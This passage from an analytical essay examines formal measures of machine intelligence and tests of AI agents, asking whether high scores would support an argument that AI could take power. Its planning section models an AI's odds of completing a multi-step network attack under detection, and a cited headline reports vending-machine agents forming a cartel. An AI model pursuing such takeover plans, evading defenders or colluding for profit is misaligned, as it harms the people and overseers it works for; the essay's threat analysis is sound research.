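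The lower limit removes simple environments but doesn't add realistic ones. A measure that started at 16,000 bits would mostly test agents on short rules with long stretches of patternless data. Giving equal weight to environments of the same size would be worse. Hibbard proves that every agent gets the same score if environments never return to an earlier state and all those with the same number of states count equally. Our universe seems to meet the first condition, since the second law of thermodynamics prevents it from returning exactly to an earlier state. Hibbard therefore returns to weighting environments by program length, within the limits and in the numerical language.

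### Levels instead of weights

Two years later, Hibbard's *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments* replaced the weighted total with levels of increasingly difficult environments. It defines an agent's intelligence as the highest level the agent can pass. Hibbard objects that Υ gives less credit for harder environments and that it counts rewards from the first round, whereas people get time to learn before anyone judges them.

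The environments are opponents, called "evaders", in a guessing game. In each round, the agent and the evader choose 0 or 1 at the same time, then see each other's choice. The agent wins if the digits match; otherwise the evader wins. An agent passes against an evader if it wins every round after some point. In the simplest version of the measure, level m contains every evader with at most m internal states, and the agent has to pass against all of them.

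Hibbard proves that for each level, some agent can pass it. The agent lists all the evaders on that level, simulates them, copies the prediction of the first one on the list, and removes each evader that gets a digit wrong. Eventually the first evader left on the list always matches the real one. The list grows quickly with the number of states, because there are (2m)²ᵐ possible evaders with m states and a fixed starting state, or about 10²⁶ for ten states. For every m, some evader beats every agent with m states, so no finite machine can pass every level.

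Unlike Υ, this measure guarantees something about particular environments, because an agent at level 1,000 eventually beats every evader with 1,000 states or fewer. The strong agent whose one exception is to act at random forever after a certain 300-bit string could not reach that level. An evader with about 300 states can produce that string and then repeat a trivial pattern, which the agent would never learn to predict. The exception barely lowers the agent's Υ but limits its level to about 300.

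The guarantee covers only guessing games, in which no action can kill the agent or make it lose more than one round. A single failure also determines the score. If a bug made an excellent robot lose to one evader with three states, the robot would remain at level 2 no matter what else it could do.

A more general version of Hibbard's measure requires a choice similar to that of a reference machine. This version sorts evaders by how fast their computing time may grow during the game, so someone has to decide how to order the possible growth rates. Hibbard suggests allowing a fixed number of steps per round for the first hundred levels, and a number proportional to the length of the game so far for the next hundred. A follow-up, *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* (2021), calls his method of measuring growth "somewhat arbitrary" and surveys alternatives.

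### Choosing the tasks that matter

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel builds the choice into the definition openly. In Goertzel (2009), *Toward a General Theory of General Intelligence*, he sets out to avoid both excessive mathematical generality and excessive anthropomorphism, by defining intelligence relative to an assumed measure of how simple goals and environments are. His *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010) introduces "pragmatic general intelligence", an agent's ability to achieve goals in environments relative to a stated probability distribution over both. If w(μ) is the weight of an environment and u(g) the weight of a goal, the simplest score of this kind is

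$$\sum_{\mu,\,g} w(\mu)\,u(g)\,V(\pi,\mu,g),$$

where V(π, μ, g) is how well agent π achieves goal g in environment μ.

In Υ, a goal that takes many bits to define, such as making diamonds, lowers the weight of its environment. Goertzel's definition removes this oddity by separating goals from environments, so a goal can count heavily simply because people care about it.

The results then depend on what people care about, because the formula doesn't determine the weights. Suppose agent A has a value of 0.9 at negotiating and 0.2 at designing chips, while agent B has 0.3 and 0.8. If negotiating gets 70 per cent of the weight and designing chips gets the rest, A scores 0.69 and B scores 0.45. If negotiating gets 20 per cent, A scores 0.34 and B scores 0.70.

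Goertzel also defines an "efficient" version, which adjusts the score for the computing resources an agent uses. Hibbard finds the idea interesting but still sees value in measuring whether an agent succeeds, whatever resources it uses. His view seems right for the takeover premise, since a machine that can break into a bank has that capability even if it needs a lot of computing power to do it.

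Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, come close to Goertzel's position in *From AGI to ASI*. They acknowledge the criticism that average performance over all computable worlds may not be the relevant measure for building AI systems that are useful and have an impact in our world. They say that anyone who considers the set of all computable tasks too broad could restrict it to tasks of "current and future human interest". The restriction could be hard, excluding all other tasks, or soft, only making them less probable.

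Genewein and colleagues say that restricting the set of tasks outright would invalidate many of AIXI's optimality guarantees, because an agent that assumed the restriction from the start could do better. It would also require strong additional assumptions, at least implicitly. A less drastic option is to change the reference machine. They concede that this choice, which theorists often treat as irrelevant in the limit, may in practice be more than "a theoretical nuisance". They tentatively suggest collecting as much data from interesting sources as possible and training a predictor on it. The training data would then serve the same purpose as a well-chosen machine, much as background knowledge does in conditional complexity.

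To give this reply is to concede most of the objection. The report's working definitions of advanced AI refer to human tasks and human performance, and don't use Υ directly either. It defines artificial general intelligence as roughly the level of a median human on most cognitive tasks, and a superintelligence as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts in virtually all areas of human activity. To illustrate the standard for superintelligence, Genewein and colleagues imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. They say they use the score to formally ground the idea of ever broader classes of tasks, rather than literally.

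### Environments full of other agents

In *On more realistic environment distributions for defining, evaluating and developing intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues (2011) criticize Υ for leaving out other agents. They argue that, on most reference machines, an environment chosen by its simplicity weight has almost no chance of containing another agent. Adding realistic physics would not help, because an environment can have realistic physics and no other agents, as Mars does. They cite research in which chimpanzees and human children did about equally well at reasoning about space, quantities and causes, but the children did better at social tasks. On this view, an intelligence test without other agents leaves out what is most distinctive about human intelligence.

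Their remedy is the Darwin-Wallace distribution, named after the two discoverers of natural selection. It starts with a simple environment and several agents, all drawn at random with simplicity weights. Everyone has the same possible actions and observations, so no agent can win by having a better body. The agents then interact and earn rewards between −1 and 1. After each step, an agent with average reward R dies with probability

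$$d(R) = \delta\,\frac{1-R}{2} + \varepsilon,$$

where δ and ε are small numbers, and a new agent takes its place. There is also a small chance at each step that a new environment replaces the old one. This favours agents that can adapt over agents that fit one environment. After i steps, each kind of agent has a new probability of being present, and a test would draw its environments and their inhabitants accordingly.

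If δ is 0.1 and ε is 0.001, an agent that always earns the maximum lives for 1,000 steps on average, and one that always earns the minimum lives for about ten. Successful agents should therefore become more common, but how much more depends on how replacements are chosen, which the definition leaves open. If replacements always come from the original distribution, selection can make a kind of agent at most 101 times as likely as it was, because that is the largest possible ratio between two life expectancies. Even then, an agent with a 1,000-bit program would have a probability of only about 2⁻⁹⁹³.

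If replacements are drawn from the current distribution, success compounds. A rare kind of agent that earns the maximum while the others average zero becomes about 5 per cent more likely at each step, so it overcomes a 1,000-bit disadvantage in about 14,000 steps. Only this version, or one with an ε close to zero, could fill environments with capable agents as the proposal requires.

The compounding version shows that a short rule can favour complicated inhabitants. "Whatever survives this process" briefly describes a very capable agent, though running the process would take an enormous amount of computing. To score well, an agent would have to predict and respond to others that were trying to do the same to it. This is a considerable advance on Υ, but the process produces some society of adapted agents rather than ours in particular, and it gives no noticeable weight to English, banks or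 the specific ways in which people are gullible.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of the Darwin-Wallace distribution has infinitely many versions, because whoever uses it chooses the number of agents, the number of steps, the chance of death, the chance of a new environment and the reference machines. They also acknowledge that the distribution is uncomputable, and that versions that penalize running time, as Kt and the speed prior do, are intractable. As a practical substitute, they suggest building tests in stages, with agents that pass one stage inhabiting the next. They add that some reference machine could probably reproduce the distribution approximately, but that finding that machine would be much the same task as defining the distribution.

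### Letting the environments vote

Alexander tries to do without weights. To compare two agents, he treats each environment as a vote for whichever agent earns more reward there, or for a tie. He considers only deterministic agents and environments.

Suppose the rule that turns the votes into a result must meet two modest conditions. It must respect unanimous votes, and the result between two candidates must depend only on how the voters rank those two. With finitely many voters, the economist Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that only a dictatorship, in which the same voter always decides the result, meets both conditions. With infinitely many voters, other rules also meet them. Each corresponds to a list of winning blocs, which are sets of environments whose agreement settles the result. Any set that contains a winning bloc also wins, the overlap of two winning blocs wins, and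 exactly one of any set and its complement wins. Mathematicians call such a list an ultrafilter.

Without a dictator, no finite bloc of environments can win. If one could, we could split it in two, and one half would also have to win. Repeating the split would eventually leave a dictator, a single environment that decides everything. There are finitely many environments under 100 bits, so even together they have no influence on the result, which answers Alexander's objection to Υ.

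Our own world has no influence either, nor does any finite collection of worlds like it. The infinite set of all environments with our physics might be a winning bloc, in which case an agent's results everywhere else would count for nothing. If its complement wins instead, results in worlds with our physics would count for nothing. The conditions on the list don't determine which of the two wins, and nobody can check, because mathematicians can prove that lists without a dictator exist but cannot exhibit one.

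The all-or-nothing character of the vote has odd consequences. Alexander describes a team that acts as agent A if its first observation is an even number and as agent B if it is odd. One might expect the team to rank somewhere between its members. But either the environments that open with an even number win or those that open with an odd number do, so the team is exactly as intelligent as one of its members. (Alexander points out that Υ could give nearly the same result on a reference machine that made one of the two groups artificially complex.)

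The vote also doesn't account for how much an agent wins by. Alexander defends this by arguing that multiplying all the rewards in an environment by 10,000 gives an otherwise identical environment. That is reasonable for comparing agents in the abstract, but not for predicting what they could do in the world, where earning a dollar more than a rival is very different from earning a billion dollars more.

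An even more cautious comparison would rank one agent above another only if it did at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent ranks above any other under this rule. At the point where two agents first act differently, some environment gives the full reward for the first agent's action and nothing for the second's, and another environment does the reverse.

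Alexander lets the user choose which environments vote. If they are all games against a list of chess programs, the result is a comparison of chess players. Someone interested in the real world could choose environments that resemble it, but would first have to decide which ones do.

### How much a fitted weighting has to contain

A measure reveals little about capability in our world unless its weighting is fitted to that world, and fitting it relies on the sort of human judgement that a universal measure was meant to replace. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues reject hand-picked environments for this reason. They say that imitating the surroundings of adults or small children would give up the aim of a formal definition not centred on humans, and would be useless for measuring anything far beyond human intelligence.

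The dilemma has an exact form. The inequality that defended AIXI's starting beliefs, turned around, says that for any weighting w that a computer can calculate,

$$w(\mu) \le C \times 2^{\,K(w)-K(\mu)},$$

where C is a constant that depends on the reference machine. An environment can have a noticeable weight only if the weighting takes about as many bits to describe as the environment does. If our world takes 16,000 bits, a weighting that gives it a thousandth of the total must itself take about 15,990, leaving the constant aside. If the world includes the encyclopedia, the figure is about 100 million. No short and elegant rule can single out our world. The same limit applies to the combined weight of all environments that share a particular structure, such as the English language.

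A weighting can fall between the extremes, because some general features of our world take few bits to specify. Hibbard's numerical language favours environments in which similar actions have similar effects, and the compounding version of the Darwin-Wallace distribution favours those with capable opponents. Either would make Υ more informative about our world and only slightly less neutral. But neither can supply the many particular facts on which much practical ability depends.

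Adding those facts is also less objectionable than the dilemma makes it seem. Most of the 100 million bits would record things anyone can check, like the boiling point of water and the rules of English grammar, so including them doesn't prejudge which agents are intelligent. Those facts don't determine which goals to choose or how much success at each should count, so someone still has to judge, for example, whether negotiating matters more than designing chips.

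Suppose people do agree on a fitted measure that averages scores over 1,000 realistic tasks, all weighted equally. An agent that scores 0.99 would be very capable, but it could have perfect scores on 990 tasks and zero on the other ten, and those ten might be the only ones that involve persuading a suspicious stranger. A takeover argument would therefore need separate results for persuasion, hacking and strategy, which would make the average unnecessary.

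## What tests in simple environments have found

A high Υ would still be useful evidence of practical ability if the high-scoring agents that people actually build usually had it. That is an empirical question, and since about 2010 researchers have tried rough versions of the score on programs and occasionally on people.

### Random programs as environments

The Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ), which Legg and Veness introduced in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), is the closest thing to a working version of Υ. K is uncomputable, and even computable substitutes for it take a lot of computation. An earlier test had to run more than two trillion programs to establish the complexity of one 15-symbol program. Legg and Veness avoid this calculation by generating programs at random, one symbol at a time, until an end marker appears. This produces short programs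 more often than long ones, in exactly the proportion the simplicity weight requires, so a plain average of an agent's rewards over the sample already includes the weighting.

The programs are written in BF, a language with eight instructions for moving along a row of memory cells, changing the number in a cell, reading input, writing output and looping. Legg and Veness added a ninth that writes a random number, so that environments can involve chance. In each round the program reads the agent's action and writes two numbers. The first becomes the reward, on a scale from −100 to +100, and the second is what the agent observes.

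In the main tests, all these numbers ranged from 0 to 4. The three-symbol program `,..` reads the action and writes it twice, so an agent does best by always choosing 4. Adding a second comma makes the program read the previous action instead, so each reward arrives a round late.

Legg and Veness toss a coin for each program to decide whether to reverse the sign of all its rewards, so an agent that acts at random scores zero on average. They also dropped the cap on total reward. Each trial runs for a fixed number of rounds, and all rounds count equally because discounting would give the least weight to the late rounds, when an agent has learned the most.

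The test discards any program that needs more than 1,000 steps to respond. This removes only about one in ten programs, but it means no environment in the test can contain an opponent that computes for as long as the more elaborate agents do.

### Which agents came out on top

Legg and Veness ranked six agents. With trials of 100,000 rounds, the order from lowest to highest was:

| Agent | How it chooses its actions |
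|---|---|
| Random | By chance |
| Freq | Usually takes the action with the best average reward so far, ignoring what it observes |
| Q(0) | Keeps a table of how well each action pays after each observation |
| Q(λ) | Does the same, but also credits earlier actions for a later reward |
| HLQ(λ) | Works like Q(λ), but adjusts its own learning rate |
| MC-AIXI | Learns a model of its environment and simulates possible futures, as a practical approximation of AIXI |

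They had expected this order, and it held when they changed the number of symbols, the way the program lays out its output, or the limit on computing time. In shorter trials every agent scored lower and MC-AIXI lost its lead, because its more complex model takes longer to learn. Simulating more futures consistently raised MC-AIXI's score, so AIQ rewards looking ahead, at least in this agent. Taking more of its history into account seemed to stop helping beyond a modest depth.

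Agreement with expectations is weak evidence that a test measures intelligence, and Legg and Veness say no experiment could confirm that it does. The test also covers only a narrow range of ability. None of the six agents could read a sentence or run a shop, so we can't learn from their ranking whether practical skill rises with the score.

Their sample of 200,000 programs is more informative about the complaint that tiny environments decide everything. Almost 40 per cent of the programs had ten symbols or fewer, and a significant share had 20 or more. Legg and Veness found those with fewer than five symbols uninteresting, but by 30 symbols many were "quite incomprehensible". If the nine instructions and the end marker are equally likely, each symbol takes about 3.3 bits, so 30 symbols take about 100 bits. The environments under 100 bits, which according to Alexander almost completely determine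 an agent's Υ, therefore include many that they could not understand by reading the program.

A long program can behave very simply, though, and Legg and Veness know only the length of one program that produces an environment, not the environment's true complexity. So the share of complex environments in the test may be much smaller than the share of long programs.

Later results have been mixed. Vadinský (2018), in *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems*, repeated the original tests and got similar results for the four simpler learning agents but different ones for MC-AIXI. Contrary to Legg and Veness, he found that the number of available actions made some difference. He considers the test reliable overall but sensitive to its settings, and suspects it is too simple, because the gaps between agents are small. Even so, in a survey published the same year, *An Overview of Approaches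 Evaluating Intelligence of Artificial Systems*, he judged AIQ the most suitable practical test then available.

Vadinský and Zeman (2024), in *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, tested two newer methods that use neural networks. One was Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO), which OpenAI used to train the program that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019. The agents' scores differed widely after short training, but with enough time both newer methods reached about the same maximum as classical Q-learning, the table-based method in the middle of the 2011 ranking. OpenAI's program had a far larger network and much more practice, so its score can't be inferred from these results. Neural networks are useful mainly when there are too many possible observations to list in a table, so they have little advantage in an environment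 that shows the agent one of five symbols at a time.

### A test that adapts to the agent

*Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) argues that sampling environments by simplicity weight makes a poor test. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe estimate that about 16 environments, those with a K of 4 bits or less, would carry about 95 per cent of the weight. They also doubt that an agent that solves every problem under 20 bits and none above is more intelligent than one that does reasonably well everywhere.

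Their estimate assumes a reference machine on which some environment has a K of one bit. On the BF machine, four bits are barely enough for one symbol, and a program needs at least two symbols to both read and write. The 95 per cent figure therefore doesn't hold for Υ in general, though their doubt about the 20-bit agent doesn't depend on it.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe propose an "anytime" test that adjusts to whoever is taking it, instead of using a fixed sample of environments. It starts with very simple environments and very little time in each, then moves on to more complex ones and allows more time. An examiner can stop it at any point and get an estimate, which improves the longer the test runs. Psychologists already use adaptive tests for people, but they estimate how hard each question is from earlier candidates' results. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe instead calculate the complexity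 of each environment, using a version of Kt, the complexity measure that also takes running time into account.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe want their test to work for both very fast and very slow agents, but using real time creates opportunities to cheat. Suppose the score is the average reward per action. An agent could act at random until a lucky streak made its average positive, then do nothing for the rest of the session. To prevent this, they count only part of the record when an agent stops early. If it makes ten moves in the first minute of a ten-minute session and then stops, only the first move counts, so the lucky streak that led it to stop is left out of its score.

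They also restrict the environments. Rewards run from −1 to 1, an agent that acts at random must average zero reward in the long run, and at every point the agent's actions must still be able to affect its later rewards. This last condition removes environments that give the same rewards whatever the agent does, which waste testing time. They decided not to require that every mistake be reversible, because many real environments allow mistakes that can't be undone. But their condition still rules out fatal mistakes, since nothing a dead agent does can affect its rewards. The game with the twenty banknotes, in which the thirteenth "yes" gets the player shot, could not appear in the test. An agent could therefore get an excellent score without showing that it can avoid fatal mistakes.

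### Twenty people and a learning program

In *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011), Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues gave a simplified version of this test to people and to Q-learning. Their version did not adapt to the candidate. The 20 people were PhD students, researchers and teachers from a university department, aged 20 to 50. Each took a test of seven environments, and Q-learning took the same 20 tests.

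Each player saw between three and nine coloured squares and three symbols on the screen. One symbol represented the player. The other two, called Good and Evil, moved between squares in a repeating pattern, and Good left positive rewards in the squares it visited while Evil left negative ones. The researchers didn't tell players which symbol was which, and chose symbols that gave no hint. Players could move only between connected squares, and the connections differed between environments. The smallest environment lasted 20 moves and the largest 80. The whole test had 350 moves and was meant to take about 20 minutes.

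Q-learning averaged 0.259 and the people 0.237, a difference that was not statistically significant (P = 0.506). The two also did not differ significantly in how they coped with larger environments. Both did worse when the pattern of movement was more complex, as measured by how far a standard compression program could shorten it.

A sample of 20 people can't show that two averages are equal. A 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the published figures, runs from about 0.05 in the people's favour to about 0.09 in the program's. So the people could have been slightly better, but the interval excludes a gap anywhere near as large as one would expect between university staff and a method that can be described on one page.

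The comparison favoured the program in some ways. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues chose its two main settings by trying 400 combinations, each for 1,000 sessions in random environments with episodes of 10,000 moves. If each session was one episode, the program had four billion moves of preparation, while the people had none. But the researchers could not erase people's memories between environments, so a person could reuse a good strategy, while Q-learning started each environment with an empty table.

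Insa-Cabrera and colleagues say they don't consider Q-learning very intelligent, and infer that the test was not general enough, rather than that people are no more intelligent than the program. They mainly blame the preference for short programs, which they say produces very simple patterns and prevents rich interaction, even in environments with a high K. This was one reason for the Darwin-Wallace distribution, which fills environments with other adapting agents.

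Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2012) give other explanations in *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone*. Good and Evil never reacted to the player, there was no noise, and the environments were small enough to represent in a table. What was learned in one environment also didn't help much in the next, and people should have an advantage when they can build on earlier learning. Legg and Veness similarly suspect that computers are better suited than people to environments made of random patterns.

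These explanations are plausible, and they make the result count more against Υ as a sign of practical ability. The 20 people could presumably find their way around a city, hold down a job and persuade a colleague to do them a favour. Q-learning, as tested, could do none of this. Yet the two had practically the same score, so in this test the score gave almost no indication of which candidate had abilities that matter outside it. The experiment shows that a preference for simple environments can hide an enormous difference in practical ability. It doesn't show that a machine with a *very* high score could be equally incapable outside the test, because the scores were modest on a scale that goes up to 1.

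### Why such tests work better for people

Tests built on the same theory can compare people well. One is the C-test, which Hernández-Orallo helped to develop in the 1990s. Test-takers give the next letter in each of several series, which are graded in difficulty by Kt. One of the easier series is a, d, g, j, which continues with m. A harder one is a, a, z, c, y, e, x, which alternates between the alphabet running backwards from a (a, z, y, x) and every other letter running forwards (a, c, e), so the next letter is g. According to Insa-Cabrera and colleagues, people's results on the C-test correlated highly with those on a conventional IQ test.

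IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* notes that IQ results often predict key outcomes, including academic ones, for people in high-income countries. One might therefore expect a machine that does well on the C-test to do well outside the test too.

In 2003 Pritika Sanghi and Dowe undermined that hope by showing that a relatively simple program could score reasonably well on some typical IQ tests, although it was built for these tests and could do little else. Letter puzzles are useful for comparing people because people have similar brains and upbringings. Someone who can solve the harder series probably has a good memory and can keep several ideas in mind at once, and those abilities help at school and at work. A program, however, can solve the same series with a routine that has no other use.

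The bridge premise linking test scores to practical ability may therefore hold for people but not for machines. It may also hold for only some kinds of machine, depending on how each achieves a high score.

### Games that people can solve

Tests of current AI models in small unfamiliar environments have produced almost the opposite result to the 2011 experiment. The best known belong to the ARC-AGI series, which the AI researcher François Chollet began. In Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel*, one of the organisers explains that they define intelligence as the ability to learn new things. They point out that a program that has mastered chess or Go can't learn English. A question in the first version of ARC-AGI demonstrates a small skill, which the candidate then has to use.

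In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of short interactive games without instructions. Players have to find out by experiment what the actions do and what counts as winning. People can solve every game. Among leading AI models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50 per cent, according to the April revision of the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*.

The same model was very good at long practical tasks, although it did very badly in games that ordinary people work out for themselves. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "50 per cent time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes about half the time. METR put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon on software tasks at about 12 hours, which is more than a working day.

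Prior knowledge probably explains most of this difference. A model's enormous training set of text and code contains many solutions to problems like those in METR's tasks, but no instructions for a newly invented game. A poor result in small, new environments therefore does not prove that a system is harmless.

The takeover premise depends on the opposite inference, from a high score to practical ability, and the evidence for it is less clear. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly during 2026. The foundation reported 30.16 per cent for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September. Both models are also far better at practical work than models from a year earlier, so the two kinds of skill have improved together across generations.

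That doesn't show that one causes the other. Companies add computing power, data and new training methods at once, and any of these could raise both scores. The comparison with time horizons also can't be updated, because METR has published no figure for either of the newer models. METR considers its measurements unreliable beyond 16 hours because its current collection has too few tasks that long.

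GPT-6 Astra's score depended heavily on its harness, the software that passes a game's observations to the model and the model's actions back to the game. The model scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness. On the same day it scored 99.9 per cent with another harness, which uses features OpenAI designed for managing the model's record of what has happened. In Legg and Hutter's terms, the model with one harness and the model with the other are two agents, because the model and its harness choose the actions together. A practical capability may depend just as heavily on the software around a model, and a score obtained with one harness is poor evidence about what the model could do with another.

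### How far ARC-AGI-3 stands in for Υ

ARC-AGI-3 tests several abilities that Υ is supposed to reward, such as exploring, working out the rules and adjusting to them. But people designed its games and chose ones that people can solve, whereas Υ weights environments by the length of their shortest programs, whether or not people find them natural. On an ordinary reference machine, even a game whose shortest program filled only a kilobyte would have negligible weight, so an agent could fail every game in the collection and lose almost none of its Υ.

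The choice of games also helps explain why people did much better in 2026 than in 2011. Both tests use small, unfamiliar environments with no instructions. In the 2011 experiment, a random procedure generated the connections between squares and the movements of Good and Evil, and people did no better than a table. The designers of ARC-AGI-3 built its games for human players, and people beat the most advanced models, at least for a few months. Which candidate looked more intelligent depended on where the environments came from, much as Leike and Hutter's results about reference machines would suggest.

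This makes ARC-AGI-3 the better of the two guides to practical ability. A game that people find natural probably has objects that persist, causes with local effects and goals that make sense, as the physical world does. ARC-AGI-3 fits the world better because its designers drew on their knowledge of the world, which Legg and Hutter deliberately left out of Υ. A high score on ARC-AGI-3 is therefore not evidence that a high Υ would bring practical ability.

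### Does skill at games carry over?

A more direct way to test the bridge premise is to take a program trained only on simple games and see what else it can do. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Delfosse and Blüml (2025) tested game-playing agents on easier versions of the games they had learned. The agents failed at some of these, including crossing a road after the cars had been removed. In Pong, a simple form of table tennis, they failed to catch the ball when the opponent's paddle became easier to beat.

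A person who can play the full game hardly notices such a change. An agent might fail because it learned the wrong thing. If the opponent's paddle normally follows the ball, for instance, a program can play well by watching the paddle, but it will play badly when the paddle stops moving. The paper's title overstates the result, which covers only agents trained on particular games. A system with broader training might have had no trouble. But if an agent's skill at a game doesn't carry over to an easier version of that game, there is little reason to expect it to help with running a business.

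The result also gives some support to Legg and Hutter's preference for simple environments. A road without cars can probably be described by a shorter program than a road with them, so Υ would give it more weight, and an agent that could cross only the busy road would score lower for failing on the empty one. Tests with only difficult tasks can miss this kind of failure because they rest on the assumption that an agent that succeeds at the full game understands the easy parts.

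A good score across many simple environments makes it less likely that an agent relies on a trick that works in only one of them. It doesn't show that the agent has whatever else it would need for practical work. MC-AIXI came first in Legg and Veness's ranking, but its only experience was of random programs, from which it couldn't learn facts about the world such as what a bank is.

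## Planning and acquiring resources

Bostrom's and Carlsmith's lists of what a dangerous system could do both include planning and ways of gaining money and influence. Υ is much more plausible as a measure of planning than of the ability to gain money and influence, because an agent that looks ahead has some advantage in almost any environment where its actions affect later rewards.

### The playground slide

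Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a playground slide. In each round, an agent at the bottom can rest or climb. Resting in round k gives a reward of 2⁻ᵏ⁻⁴. Climbing gives no reward, but in the next round the agent slides down regardless of the action it chooses, and sliding in round k gives a reward of 2⁻ᵏ.

An agent that always rests collects 1/16 in total. One that climbs in every odd round and slides in every even round collects 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 and so on, for a total of 1/3, more than five times as much. An agent that considers only the next reward never climbs, because resting gives an immediate reward and climbing doesn't. Legg and Hutter address this with an agent that estimates its next two rewards and picks the action with the larger sum.

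The foresight to accept a small loss now for a larger gain next counts for far more in Υ than skill at chess, because this trade-off takes very few bits to describe and occurs in a great many simple environments. MC-AIXI scored higher in Legg and Veness's test when it simulated more futures, which is consistent with this.

But the agent has to discover the slide before it can plan to use it. Legg and Hutter's agent acts at random one round in ten, and half of those random actions are climbs. If it starts out resting, it will wait 20 rounds on average for its first climb, and by then the remaining rewards are about a millionth of the original ones. It sometimes climbs early by luck, but even if it learns everything from one climb and never makes another mistake, its expected total is only about 0.088, compared with 0.0625 for resting forever and 0.333 for climbing from the start. An agent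 gets most of the benefit of planning only if it expects the slide from the beginning or explores very early.

### How far ahead to look

Looking two rounds ahead is enough for the slide, but most other tasks need more foresight. An agent that discounts each later round by a further 5 per cent looks about 20 rounds ahead. Legg and Hutter object to any such limit because for every horizon there is a task that needs a longer one. They say that looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess.

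Suppose the slide is taller, with a ladder of n rungs, and the agent gets no reward until it reaches the top. An agent that looks fewer than n rounds ahead will never start climbing if resting gives even a small reward, because climbing gives none within the rounds it considers.

Υ has no fixed horizon, so it gives credit for plans of any length, not only for short, trivial tasks. The credit also falls slowly as plans get longer. If an environment has a tall slide for the agent to climb, its program has to include the number of rungs, but it can encode one million in about 28 bits, fewer than four arbitrary characters of text take up. An environment that requires a million-step plan can therefore have a far larger weight than one that contains a single sentence of English.

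Simple environments lack variety. If a task has a million steps that are all alike, like the rungs of a ladder, a short program can describe them all. If the steps differ in arbitrary ways, like the numbers in a long combination lock, the description takes about a million bits. Most practical plans lie between the two. Opening a shop, for example, involves a lease, permits, suppliers and staff, and skill at one of these is little help with the others.

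The rules also have to be learnable. Suppose an agent falls to the bottom of the ladder whenever it rests. If it chooses at random between climbing and resting, it will climb ten rungs in a row about once in a thousand attempts, and a hundred rungs practically never. To plan the climb, an agent needs earlier evidence of a reward at the top, perhaps from shorter ladders. Planning can raise an agent's Υ in environments that provide such evidence, let the agent survive its early mistakes, and reward it when it succeeds.

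### Plans without practice

An AI planning to take power from humanity would have few chances to practise. Its early steps might resemble ordinary business or computer crime, but a failed attempt could alert people, who would then try to prevent another.

The number of retries matters a great deal in a long plan. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, has a simulated computer network (2026) in which an attack takes 32 steps. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an agent succeeds at each of 32 steps half the time. If it can always try again, it will certainly finish, after 64 attempts on average. Now suppose that each failure has some chance q of alerting a defender who shuts the agent out for good. If p is the chance of success at each attempt, the chance of getting through a step is

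$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,q}.$$

With p at a half and q at 2 per cent, the agent completes all 32 steps about 53 per cent of the time. With q at 20 per cent, an equally skilled agent does so about 0.3 per cent of the time. If the agent gets only one attempt at each step, a 95 per cent success rate per step gives it a 19 per cent chance of finishing.

Researchers can restart a simulated network after a failed run, so the best of many runs shows what an agent can do when things go well. An agent that gets only one real attempt at a plan must be reliable. METR's time horizons are based on tasks that a model completes only about half the time. If a plan required ten such tasks to each succeed on the first attempt, and the results were independent, it would have about a one in a thousand chance of succeeding.

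Someone planning a takeover would also have to act without knowing important facts, such as who is monitoring a computer system or whether a business partner intends to pay. Υ includes environments where some facts are hidden from the agent, but in a simple environment those facts either follow a short rule that the agent may discover or are arbitrary data that no agent could guess. In our world, other people often know the useful facts, and asking them may reveal the plan.

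Simple environments rarely contain other agents, so practice in them gives little experience of opponents who change their methods after each encounter, as human opponents would.

The bridge premise for planning is therefore that an agent with a high Υ can also carry out long and varied plans that it cannot rehearse, even when important facts are hidden and it is up against people who respond to its actions. Genewein and colleagues think that current methods may lead a long way towards superintelligence, but they list robust planning among the practical weaknesses of today's models.

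### A year with a vending machine

Simulated businesses test more of this premise than slides do. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by letting them run businesses, made *Vending-Bench 2*, in which a model manages a simulated vending machine for a year and is scored on the money in its account at the end. The model has to find suppliers, negotiate with them, order stock, set prices and pay daily fees. Deliveries arrive late, customers demand refunds, and some suppliers overcharge or go out of business. The record of the year runs to many millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

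The model starts with $500, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, which covered the results in February 2026. These are some of the average balances after five runs:

| Model | Balance after a year | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | just under $5,500 | February 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | just over $8,000 | February 2026 |
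| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | September 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | September 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | September 2026 |

The best result nearly doubled in about seven months. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* notes that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000 in a year. GPT-6 Astra made about a quarter of that. The human figure doesn't come from people taking the test, so the true gap might be smaller or larger.

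Some of the mistakes are about hidden facts. OpenAI's older GPT-5.1 paid one supplier before getting the details of the order, and the supplier turned out to have gone out of business. It also bought soda for $2.40 a can and energy drinks for $6. Andon Labs attributed the model's poor results mainly to too much trust in its surroundings.

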